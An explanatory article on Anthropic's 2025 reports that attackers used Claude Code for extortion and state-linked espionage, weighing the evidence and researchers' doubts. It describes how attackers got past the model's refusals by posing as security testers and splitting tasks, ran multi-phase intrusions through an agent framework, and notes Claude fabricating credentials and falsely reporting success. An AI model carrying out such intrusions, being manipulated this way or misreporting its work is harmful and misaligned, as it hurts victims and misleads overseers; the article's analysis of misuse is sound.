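# Anthropic's 2025 reports of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks and the skeptical response from security researchers

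## What did Anthropic report in August 2025, and what is "vibe hacking"?

In August and November 2025, Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, published accounts of attackers who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations. The August account describes a criminal who stole data and demanded money to keep it private. The November account describes espionage that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security researchers argued loudly about the November account but hardly at all about the August one. The August case still matters to that argument because Anthropic later called the espionage an escalation from it, and by then the company was describing the August case in different terms.

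### Coding agents, intrusions and threat reports

A coding agent can run commands on the user's computer as well as answer in text. The user states a goal in ordinary language, the model picks a command, the software runs it, and the model uses the output to pick the next one. Anthropic describes agents as models that run in loops and chain tasks together with only occasional human input in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the web summary of its November report. Claude Code works this way from the terminal, the text window through which programmers control a machine. Programmers use it to write and repair software, but a terminal can run network scanners and password crackers just as easily. The main obstacles to misuse are the model's training to refuse harmful requests and the company's monitoring of accounts.

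Most intrusions go through recognizable stages. Attackers first look for targets and weaknesses (reconnaissance), then get in, often through a flaw in an exposed system or with a stolen password. Once inside, they collect more credentials, gain higher privileges and move to other machines on the same network (lateral movement). Then they copy data out (exfiltration), which they may read if they are spies, or sell or hold for ransom if they are criminals. Security teams describe these steps using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

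A threat intelligence report is a published account of such activity, meant to help others recognize and stop it. It normally names or labels the attacker, describes the victims and methods, and judges who is responsible (attribution). It also normally lists indicators of compromise, which are traces such as domains, network addresses and file hashes that defenders can search for in their own records. Anthropic has since published reports of this kind. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names one actor's malware, links that actor to a Russian group already known from public reporting, and includes indicators. The same report explains that "GTG" in its labels stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's term for an actor it has seen abusing AI.

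Security firms usually write these reports using the logs and malware they find on clients' networks. An AI company can instead examine what the attacker typed, what the model replied, and any command output that came back into the session. It cannot see the attacker's other tools, and it sees the victim's network only as far as the session shows it. It can therefore establish what a user asked the model to do more easily than how much harm followed. For example, a session may show that a login worked, but it probably will not show a ransom payment. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its full November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which said the company had visibility only into Claude usage.

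### Where the term comes from

"Vibe hacking" is a play on "vibe coding", a term the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026) defines the original term as building an application by telling a model what to make, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. "Vibe hacking" was in use by the end of June. LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) credited Matthew Gault of Wired with using it for a rising wave of AI-augmented attacks, a description that could cover almost any use of a model by a hacker.

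Anthropic took the phrase "vibe hacking" from security researchers and used it more narrowly, for attackers who have a coding agent carry out operations on victims' networks. Under that definition, a criminal who tells an agent to break into a network and lets it run the commands is vibe hacking, but one who has a chatbot draft a phishing email is not. Malwarebytes' *Claude AI chatbot abused to launch "cybercrime spree"* (2025) explained the idea by comparing it to vibe coding. The comparison helps somewhat, but it suggests an attacker who neither knows nor cares how the break-in works. Anthropic called the actor sophisticated, and the actor had written out detailed methods for the agent to follow.

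### The GTG-2002 case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published on 27 August 2025, leads with an extortion campaign "potentially affecting" at least 17 organizations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. An actor whom Anthropic labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code in the campaign. Much of the press coverage omitted "potentially". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaign appeared to come from one individual outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*. Anthropic declined to identify all the victims.

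This actor copied sensitive data and threatened to publish it, instead of encrypting files and demanding payment for the key as conventional ransomware attackers do. Anthropic wrote in one passage that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

Before any of the break-ins, GTG-2002 wrote instructions for Claude Code in a file named CLAUDE.md. Claude Code reads this file as background to every request, so programmers don't have to repeat their conventions in each session. GTG-2002's file contained preferred attack methods, a scheme for ranking targets, and a cover story that the user was testing network security under official support contracts. The story was plausible because companies do hire people to break into their systems. Those testers use the same tools and commands as thieves, so many of their requests to an agent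 look the same.

Anthropic then described the operation in five phases. Each description ends with a note on the AI's role but has no such note on the human's, which readers have to infer from the rest of the text.

In the first phase, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an office network from outside. It flagged the vulnerable ones and wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and technology. The human supplied the methods and priorities in the file and seems to have taken whatever targets the scans found, since Anthropic called the targeting opportunistic.

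The second phase was breaking into networks and finding credentials. Claude Code mapped internal networks, identified the servers that hold databases and control user accounts, and extracted several sets of credentials. Anthropic describes Claude's role inconsistently. It says Claude "scanned" and "extracted", as an operator would, but also that it gave "assistance" and "guidance" on gaining privileges and moving laterally, as an adviser would to someone else at the keyboard. The November report adds that the actor began intrusions with compromised VPNs. Anthropic did not explain whether Claude's scans had led to those VPNs or the human already had a way in.

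In the next phase, malware development, Claude Code disguised an existing tool for tunnelling traffic out of a network so that Windows' built-in antivirus would miss it, and wrote a substitute from scratch. When the first attempts at evasion failed, it supplied other techniques. The human's role is clearer in this phase than in the others, because Anthropic wrote that the actor specifically used Claude to disguise malicious programs as legitimate Microsoft ones.

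In the fourth phase, Claude extracted and sorted the stolen records. They included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and, from a defense contractor, documents subject to US export controls. The work is tedious for a person, but an agent can do it for several victims at once.

In the last phase, extortion, Claude used victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It then wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's own figures and headcount, threatened regulatory trouble specific to the victim's industry, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The notes appeared on victims' machines at startup. Claude also drew up what Anthropic called "profit plans", which compared blackmailing the organization with selling its data or going after individuals in the data. The human had set the goal of making money and stood to collect any payments. Gizmodo reported that it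 was unclear how many organizations had paid.

### Simulated examples, and Anthropic's response

Anthropic illustrated the case with an instruction file, session summaries, a profit plan and a ransom note, all labelled as simulated. The shorter web version, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes the ransom note as an illustration that its threat intelligence team made after analyzing files from the real operation. There are good reasons for simulating these materials, since genuine notes would expose victims and a genuine instruction file would help imitators, but readers have only Anthropic's reconstruction and none of the original evidence. Some of the more telling details appear only in the simulated material, including a request to communicate in Russian and a remark that the actor had disabled confirmations, the points at which a user approves an agent's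 next step. If the real sessions ran that way, Claude was acting for stretches with nobody checking each command, which would bear directly on how autonomous it was.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier (an automated screening tool) for this type of activity, and added a second detection method. It also shared technical indicators with recipients described as "key partners" in the full report and "relevant authorities" in the web version, but did not publish the indicators.

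The report's other cases include North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Western technology companies, a seller of AI-written ransomware, and a Chinese actor who used Claude against Vietnamese infrastructure for nine months. Anthropic did publish the ransomware seller's dark-web address and contact email, which others can search for.

### How Anthropic's description changed

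In August, Anthropic stressed how much it thought Claude had decided. It wrote that the instruction file was "simply a preferential guide" and that the operation still used Claude Code to make "both tactical and strategic decisions" about how to get into networks, which data to take, and how to word the demands. In the web version, Claude "was allowed to make" these decisions, which at least implies that a person allowed it. Klein went further in an interview with The Verge, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark quoted in OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

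By November, Anthropic had a case that it considered more autonomous than GTG-2002. It wrote that humans in the GTG-2002 case had "remained very much in the loop directing operations".

The two descriptions can be reconciled if "end-to-end" means only that Claude had a hand in every stage, from the first scan to the ransom note, since a person can direct each stage while an agent carries it out. Anthropic's August claim that AI made strategic decisions about targeting, exploitation and monetization is harder to reconcile, because those are more or less the decisions that someone directing an operation would make. The November documents contain no new evidence about GTG-2002 that would account for the change. Anthropic had used the case in August as its main example of AI used to an "unprecedented" degree, but by November was presenting it as an earlier and lesser case.

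Anthropic gave no estimate of Claude's share of the work in GTG-2002 and no count of how often the human stepped in. It described these only in qualitative terms, so readers can't measure how large the jump was between the two cases.

The reported dates also differ. In its late-August report, Anthropic placed the attacks on the 17 organizations "in just the last month", and The Hacker News (2025) dated the thefts to July. Gizmodo reported an operation of more than three months, and in November Anthropic referred to findings "identified in June 2025". A long campaign that Anthropic first noticed in June, with 17 victims in a single later month, would fit all of these accounts. It would fit less well with Anthropic's statement that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, unless the actor came back with new ones. Anthropic gave no start or end date that would settle the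 question.

### How practitioners received the report

Anthropic's account met little dispute in August. News outlets relayed it as the company gave it. The Japan Times (2025) attributed the word "unprecedented" to Anthropic, and Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) called the case one of the first reported of its kind. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's summary at length and added, "This is scary." He judged what Anthropic described to be a significant improvement on what had been possible a few years earlier.

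Specialists quoted in the press mostly accepted the facts as reported and discussed their implications. In ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have 'weaponized' its tools*, Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said that even relatively low-skilled actors could now launch sophisticated attacks. The case of the ransomware seller, who apparently could not have built the product without Claude, supports that conclusion better than GTG-2002 does. Klein's claim about GTG-2002, the extortion case, was narrower, that one sophisticated person could now do the work of a team. Some readers also thought the attacks were more autonomous than Anthropic had described. Forrester told its clients in *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* that AI was now orchestrating attacks "often without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote about GTG-2002 in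 November.

Most reservations were about how significant the misuse was or how Anthropic responded to it. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast on North Korean hackers, said in the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves", and that many ransomware intrusions still relied on phishing and unpatched software. The Register, a technology news site, compared account bans to a game of Whack-a-Mole that had already failed at Google and Meta, in a passage reproduced by Briefly as *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware*. On the forum LessWrong, beneath a copy of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, one reader objected to the word "disrupting" for action the company took after the crimes had happened. Another replied that the word was fair because the operations were still going on.

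A reader who signed as Matt commented under Schneier's post that it was entirely possible Anthropic was overselling its agent's role, as AI vendors tend to. Matt also complained that the company had stayed vague about what the agent did.

Kevin Beaumont, a well-known security researcher, expressed a similar view only in November, when he posted about the espionage report, "It's odd. Their prior one was, too." BleepingComputer, a security news site, brought the remark to a wide audience in an article that survives in a copy, Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. Beaumont did not explain there what had been odd about the August report, but he also complained of a lack of indicators "again", which would apply to GTG-2002.

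## What does Anthropic say happened in the November 2025 espionage case?

Anthropic described the espionage case on 13 November 2025, in a 13-page report and a shorter summary on its website. Five weeks later Logan Graham testified about it under oath before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what its models could do in the wrong hands. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), adds several details that the November documents left out, but all three documents give the company's own account.

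### Thirty targets and a handful of breaches

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated systems for spotting misuse flagged suspicious activity, and staff began to investigate. Graham testified that the system flagged the activity within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, so the campaign probably began in the first half of the month. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate", and worked with the authorities. Graham added that the company took steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers.

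Anthropic labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and identified them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called that "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

The group targeted roughly 30 organizations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number and named no victims. It did write that Claude had gained access to major technology corporations and government agencies. In written testimony, Graham stated more plainly that most of the attempts failed.

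Many retellings wrongly described all 30 targets as victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that Anthropic claimed the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". Fox Business stated in a subheading that Claude Code had infiltrated 30 organizations, although its article mentioned that only a few attempts had worked. MITRE's entry for the case in its ATT&CK catalogue, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, could easily give readers the same impression, because it describes every stage from reconnaissance to exfiltration and then places them all at "approximately 30 entities". In its letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) correctly described intrusion attempts against about 30 targets and several confirmed compromises.

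At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack on the United States. In written testimony, Graham described the targets as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies" and did not say how many of the companies were American.

### The framework around Claude

GTG-1002 built an orchestration framework, whereas the August extortionist had steered Claude Code with an instruction file. An orchestration framework is software that divides an operation into tasks, passes them to the model and tracks the results. After an operator entered a target, the framework gave Claude Code a task, such as scanning a network, stored the results, and based its next request on them. Because the system kept a record of each operation, the attackers could stop and resume over several days without having to reconstruct their progress.

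The attackers ran multiple instances of Claude Code, some assigning tasks and others carrying them out. According to Graham, the attackers spread the instances across many accounts and used different instances for parts of the attacks on different targets.

Anthropic is not quite consistent about whether Claude or the framework around it directed the attacks. The full report first describes Claude as the orchestrator, breaking attacks into pieces for sub-agents, but the next paragraph describes it as an "execution engine within a larger automated system", with the framework's logic managing the move from one phase to the next. Both could be true if ordinary code managed the phases and Claude divided up the work within each one. Anthropic published only a simplified diagram, so readers can't check whether the system worked this way.

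Claude reached its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting an AI model to outside software and data. An MCP server is a program that takes the model's request, runs the tool and returns the output. GTG-1002 had servers for running commands on dedicated testing machines, controlling a web browser, analyzing code, checking vulnerabilities, and receiving the signal that confirms an exploit has worked. The tools were mostly open-source ones that professional security testers use, including network scanners, password crackers and kits for exploiting databases. Anthropic found little custom malware and wrote that the attackers' own development work had gone into connecting existing tools.

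To get Claude to cooperate, the operators posed as legitimate security testers and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

### The six phases

Anthropic divides the attack into six phases. Unlike in the August report, it notes the human's part in nearly all of them.

In the first phase, target selection, humans chose the organizations to attack, built the framework and started it. Anthropic describes Claude's direct involvement in this phase as minimal.

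Claude then carried out the reconnaissance, working on several targets at once and keeping them separate. It used an automated browser to catalogue each target's systems, examined how users logged in, and noted possible weaknesses. Across some targets it listed hundreds of services. The humans gave the initial direction and received a summary, and Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not start the next step until a person had reviewed its findings. Anthropic also includes in this phase a case where Claude mapped a victim's internal network and identified its databases. Claude would normally need to be inside the network to do that, so the phases seem to overlap.

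The third phase was finding and testing vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests, often to internal systems closed to the public. Claude researched the flaw, wrote an exploit for it, and tested the exploit with a callback, in which the vulnerable server contacts a machine the attackers control if the exploit works. Claude then wrote up the results for a human, who reviewed them and approved exploitation before Claude used the exploit to get a foothold in the network. By the time the human approved entry, Claude had presumably already tried the exploit on the target's server.

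In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials inside the network and used them to move between systems. It took authentication certificates from configuration files, tried stolen credentials on databases and other internal systems, and worked out which systems each credential could access. Anthropic says in its general account that humans authorized the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its description of this phase, however, it says they reviewed the credentials and authorized access to "particularly sensitive systems", which could mean that Claude used the credentials on less sensitive systems without asking.

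Anthropic reported the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators directed Claude to search databases, extract data, find proprietary information in it and sort it by intelligence value. In a more detailed example, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), and created a backdoor account so that the attackers could return. It then downloaded the results, analyzed them and wrote a summary. The human approved the "final exfiltration targets" at the end, after the download. Elsewhere Anthropic calls this a decision about the scope and retention of the data, so the human may have been deciding what to keep after some of it had been copied.

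The sixth phase, documentation, ran through the whole operation. Claude kept structured text files on the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and the progress of the attack. In Anthropic's account, humans had no part in writing these files, but operators used them to hand work to one another and plan next steps. Anthropic also saw evidence that the attackers passed lasting access to other teams after collecting the intelligence they wanted. If so, banning the Claude accounts alone would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

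Anthropic gave times for two of its examples:

| Example | Claude's work | Human's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours: scanning, finding the flaw, writing and testing the exploit, entering the network, exploring it | 2–10 minutes: reviewing the findings and approving exploitation |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours: logging in, copying account data, creating a backdoor account, downloading and analyzing the results | 5–20 minutes: reviewing the findings and approving the final exfiltration targets |

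Anthropic did not explain whether the ranges came from one victim or several, or how typical the examples were. The times also do not include the work of building the framework.

### The headline claims

Anthropic made the same main claims in all three documents but worded them differently, and some of the differences matter.

| Claim | Anthropic's full report | Anthropic's web summary | Graham's written testimony |
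|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share | "80-90% of tactical operations" | "80-90% of the campaign" | About 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks |
| Humans' share | "10 to 20 percent of total effort" | "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" | The other 10 to 20 percent of tasks |
| First documented case of | "a cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale" | "a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention" | "a successful, highly autonomous cyber espionage campaign" that relied on misusing AI models |
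| Claude's errors | "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" | "occasionally hallucinated credentials" | "frequently hallucinated" |

The full report applies the 80 to 90 percent figure only to tactical work, but the web summary omits that limit. Anthropic said it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish the calculation. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

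The four to six decision points appear only in the web summary, which does not list them. The full report names three kinds of approval:

- moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation
- using stolen credentials for lateral movement
- deciding what data to exfiltrate and keep

CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a human checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work. The phrase "per hacking campaign" in Anthropic's web summary is also unclear, because Anthropic uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and, in describing the reconnaissance, for the work against a single target. If the phrase refers to a single target, humans made four to six decisions for each organization that the attackers pursued through every stage, and many more than six in total.

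Anthropic hedged its "first documented case" claim with "we believe" in all three documents. In the full report, it also stated, without that hedge, that this was the first documented case of agentic AI getting into confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection. Anthropic called this the most significant of the firsts.

The full report is also the most open about Claude's mistakes. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. The web summary repeats that conclusion but says more mildly that Claude "didn't always work perfectly". In his written testimony, Graham used the full report's word "frequently", which the summary had left out, and added that Claude sometimes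 reported success when it had failed. None of the documents makes clear whether the few minutes of human review in the timing examples include checking Claude's claims.

### The corrected speed and the wording of the attribution

Anthropic corrected its web summary on 14 November, the day after publishing it. It had originally written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second". It changed this to thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, "often multiple per second". The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. The full report had given the lower rate from the start, describing thousands of requests at peak and "multiple operations per second". Anthropic kept the summary's claim that human hackers could not have matched the speed.

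The two November documents also differ in how firmly they attribute the attack. The full report states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation, while the web summary presents this as Anthropic's judgment, with the words "we assess with high confidence".

Graham repeated the "high confidence" wording in his written testimony in December, this time naming the Chinese Communist Party as the sponsor. Anthropic was more cautious in its September 2026 threat report, calling the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" without naming China in that passage. It also said the campaign's methods had since spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals.

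## Did Anthropic publish enough evidence to support its account?

Anthropic based its account of the espionage campaign on its own records and published almost none of them. Critics complained that this left defenders with nothing to search for and readers unable to check the account. Some also doubted that China was responsible, or thought the company had reasons to exaggerate. These complaints need separate answers because Anthropic could be right about the attack but wrong about who was behind it.

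### Indicators, tools and techniques

The day after publication, Kevin Beaumont objected on LinkedIn that the report had no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, in a post quoted by CyberScoop.

An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn found no domains, file hashes, named tools or MITRE ATT&CK mapping in Anthropic's report and wrote that it "smells like bullshit". djnn also asked what information the attackers had taken and how a response team could recognize an AI agent on its network. The question about stolen information was a little unfair, since Anthropic had described the theft of account details and password hashes from one victim. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted djnn at length and also pointed out that Anthropic had mentioned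 types of tool, such as network scanners and password crackers, without naming any specific ones.

Anthropic knew how to describe a case using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behavior. The contents page of its August report lists a Chinese actor who used Claude "across nearly all MITRE ATT&CK tactics". OpenAI had also mapped attackers' behavior to ATT&CK in its October 2025 report.

Published indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses an attacker used, help defenders and also let outsiders test an account of an attack. A security firm that finds a listed address in a client's logs can help confirm the attack or show that the address belonged to someone else. But indicators would not have tested Anthropic's most disputed claim, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, because a network address can't show whether Claude or a person chose the commands. To test that claim,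 outsiders would need prompts, session logs, or the calculation behind the figure.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organizations that had information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop that this was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". There can be good reasons to withhold indicators, since attackers who see a published address know to abandon that server, and some details could identify a victim. But organizations without an agreement had no indicators to search for, and the public could not use the privately shared ones to check Anthropic's account. The recipients could have vouched for the indicators, but Klein did not name any of them.

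Beaumont took the missing indicators as a sign that Anthropic did not want others to call it out, according to Digitpatrox's copy of the BleepingComputer article. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. Its silence is consistent with Beaumont's suspicion, but also with a decision to keep technical details private.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for different evidence. According to CyberScoop, she wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done as well. She also asked how the chains of agents worked, where the model hallucinated, and how often humans had to step in. She suggested that prompts, code samples and records of failures would help defenders learn. Anthropic had covered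 some of this in general terms, such as the invented credentials and the kinds of decisions humans approved, but it had not given counts or examples that would let readers judge Claude's reliability.

A month earlier, in October 2025, the security firm Volexity had published a report on AI-assisted hacking that did include techniques and indicators. The report described UTA0388, Volexity's label for a China-aligned group that used phishing emails to deliver malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, the emails cited invented institutions and sometimes mixed English, Mandarin and German in one message. The malware archives contained odd extra files, including pornographic videos and Buddhist chants. In a passage quoted by The Stack, Volexity concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models,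 but cautioned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Other services could pass on the published indicators, and OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* advised defenders to load them into their monitoring systems.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Volexity had emails and malware, so it had plenty of traces to publish but had to infer the use of AI from oddities in them. Anthropic could see the use of AI directly, but it had found little custom malware, so it probably had few useful file hashes. It should have had network addresses, though. Anthropic's Logan Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had routed their activity through an obfuscation network they controlled, which hides where traffic comes from. Addresses from such a network are ordinary indicators, even if attackers can replace them quickly.

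### Who was behind the attack?

In November, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without publishing its reasons. The Debrief's *Anthropic’s First Autonomous AI Hack Claim Exposes the New Front* listed the missing reasons, prompts, tool logs and transcripts as gaps in the report. Klein gave some of the reasons to CyberScoop, and Graham added others in his testimony to Congress.

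Klein's strongest reason may be that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. Graham similarly cited technical evidence from the obfuscation network. Reusing a server that only one known group has controlled strongly links the attackers to that group, but the link is much weaker if several groups share the network or anyone can rent it. Anthropic did not disclose what overlapped, so outsiders can't judge how strong the link is.

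Klein also cited overlaps in behavior. These are probably weaker evidence, because the attackers mostly used open-source tools that anyone can download, though the way they used those tools may have been more distinctive.

He said the targets aligned strongly with the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. This is moderate support at best, because many governments would like to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and foreign agencies. The names of the 30 targets might rule out many of them, but Anthropic published only the categories.

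The attackers' working hours are weak evidence of a link to China. Klein said they mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off, and Graham added that they followed the Chinese workday and took lunch breaks. But Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and an impostor could keep Chinese office hours on purpose. Anthropic may also have had little activity to examine, since its published timeline covers only three or four weekends.

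Klein's last reason was that the attackers paused during a Chinese holiday. This is a little more specific than office hours but just as easy to fake. The pause is also hard to place in the timeline, because neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday, and China's long autumn break in 2025 began on 1 October, when Anthropic's ten-day response should already have ended. The attackers may have stayed active longer than the published dates suggest, or Anthropic may have meant a different holiday.

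The reasons for attributing the operation to China are stronger together than separately, since someone faking a Chinese operation would have to get all of them right. But office hours and holidays only help to show where the operators were. The case for state sponsorship depends on the infrastructure, the behavior and the targets, and Anthropic didn't publish the details of any of these. Klein said he could not disclose everything that pointed to China, so Anthropic may have better evidence than it has made public.

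Some researchers doubted the attribution because a Chinese state group seemed unlikely to choose Claude. The Stack reported that a well-known security researcher who goes by The Grugq asked why China's hackers would have to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would have access to private models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were well equipped to spot misuse of theirs. She said that in the group's place, she would probably have built something in-house.

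Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group probably chose Claude for its advanced coding and agentic abilities. A group that wanted the best results might well accept the risk of losing some accounts, especially if it had hidden where it was connecting from. Anthropic's August report had already described a Chinese actor who used Claude against Vietnamese infrastructure for nine months, and OpenAI had reported that suspected China-linked attackers were using its models. The choice of an American model is therefore weak evidence against Chinese involvement.

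Saade suggested that the group "did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington that Beijing's hackers could do what people feared. There is little evidence for this. The attackers tried to hide their location and purpose, which would be odd if they wanted attention, although a state might want the world to notice an attack that it could still deny.

China's embassy dismissed the attribution as speculation, and the Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security Researchers Question Whether Coding Agents Allow Unprecedented Automated Attacks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These denials are weak evidence either way, because a government would probably deny espionage whether or not it was responsible.

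### Marketing and regulation

Cybersecurity researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff" in a post quoted in Digitpatrox's copy of the BleepingComputer article. He accepted that AI was "a super boost" but thought Anthropic had overstated its importance. The Stack reported that a consultant posting as Kostas T rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that Anthropic had shown off what its AI could do for attackers without giving defenders a single indicator.

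Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, argued that AI companies have an incentive to publicize criminal use of their products, because "the more apocalyptic the better" when it comes to marketing AI. This weakens one argument in Anthropic's favor, that no company would invent a story in which attackers got past its safeguards. The story reflects badly on Anthropic's safety work, but it also advertises a model good enough for spies to want. Anthropic's admission that Claude frequently overstated its findings is harder to explain as advertising.

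Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told US Senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted to the report with alarm, that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies seeking regulation that favors them. LeCun said Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. Meta released its models openly, so it stood to lose from such rules.

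Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it favored. In testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham asked for government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat intelligence, transparency rules for the largest developers, and continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He did not ask for the restrictions on open models that LeCun's charge would lead one to expect.

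The argument for chip limits relied heavily on the case. Graham said that US policy had constrained China's access to computing power, that Chinese operators therefore "had to use our systems", and that this was why Anthropic could catch them. If the group was not Chinese, the case does not support this argument. Even if it was, the group may have chosen Anthropic's model because it was the best available, not because it had no alternative, and Graham gave no evidence about what else it could have used. In the same statement, he said that many available models could soon be able to carry out such an attack.

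If Anthropic would benefit from telling a dramatic story whether or not it was true, its account is weaker evidence, and readers need more evidence from other sources. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the account is false. Security firms also win customers by reporting frightening attacks, and many of those attacks are real. Outsiders can often check those firms' reports against published indicators, which is one reason it mattered so much that Anthropic's report lacked them.

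A record of exaggeration would be better evidence against Anthropic than a motive, and The Stack offered one example. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and its patch. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. The episode is a fair reason to be cautious about what Anthropic says its models can do, but it concerned a blog post about one demonstration, not an investigation into an attack.

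### The House hearing and outside confirmation

Congress had a chance to ask for the missing evidence on 17 December 2025, when Graham testified under oath. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so his testimony is less likely to be deliberately false. It could still be mistaken, and he presented several disputed points as judgments or estimates.

Besides mentioning the lunch breaks and the obfuscation network, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic's detection systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, patterns that security teams write to pick out suspicious material. This partly answers The Debrief's complaint that Anthropic had not explained how it detected the attack, although Graham did not say which system had flagged the campaign or what had triggered it.

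No member asked Graham for indicators, victims' names or the evidence behind the attribution. Several treated the account as established, and Representative Josh Brecheen went further than Anthropic had, saying that complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Representative Seth Magaziner pressed Graham on why detection had taken about two weeks, and Graham attributed the delay to the attackers' efforts to avoid detection. Much of the remaining discussion was about chip exports, data centers, immigration and quantum computing.

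Anthropic had said that it coordinated with authorities, but Graham did not name any of them in his testimony, though two members asked questions that could have prompted him to. Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham replied that he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility DHS and CISA had into the misuse of AI tools, and Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics.

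The other witnesses who discussed the campaign offered no independent evidence of it during questioning. Royal Hansen, a Google security vice president, referred to "the attack described by Anthropic". Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited Anthropic's web summary in his written statement.

The press coverage also lacks independent confirmation. CyberScoop and The Stack quoted researchers on both sides of the dispute, but neither quoted a victim, a government agency or an outside security firm that confirmed the campaign from its own records. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign is not independent confirmation either, because MITRE compiles such entries from published reports and does not investigate the attacks itself.

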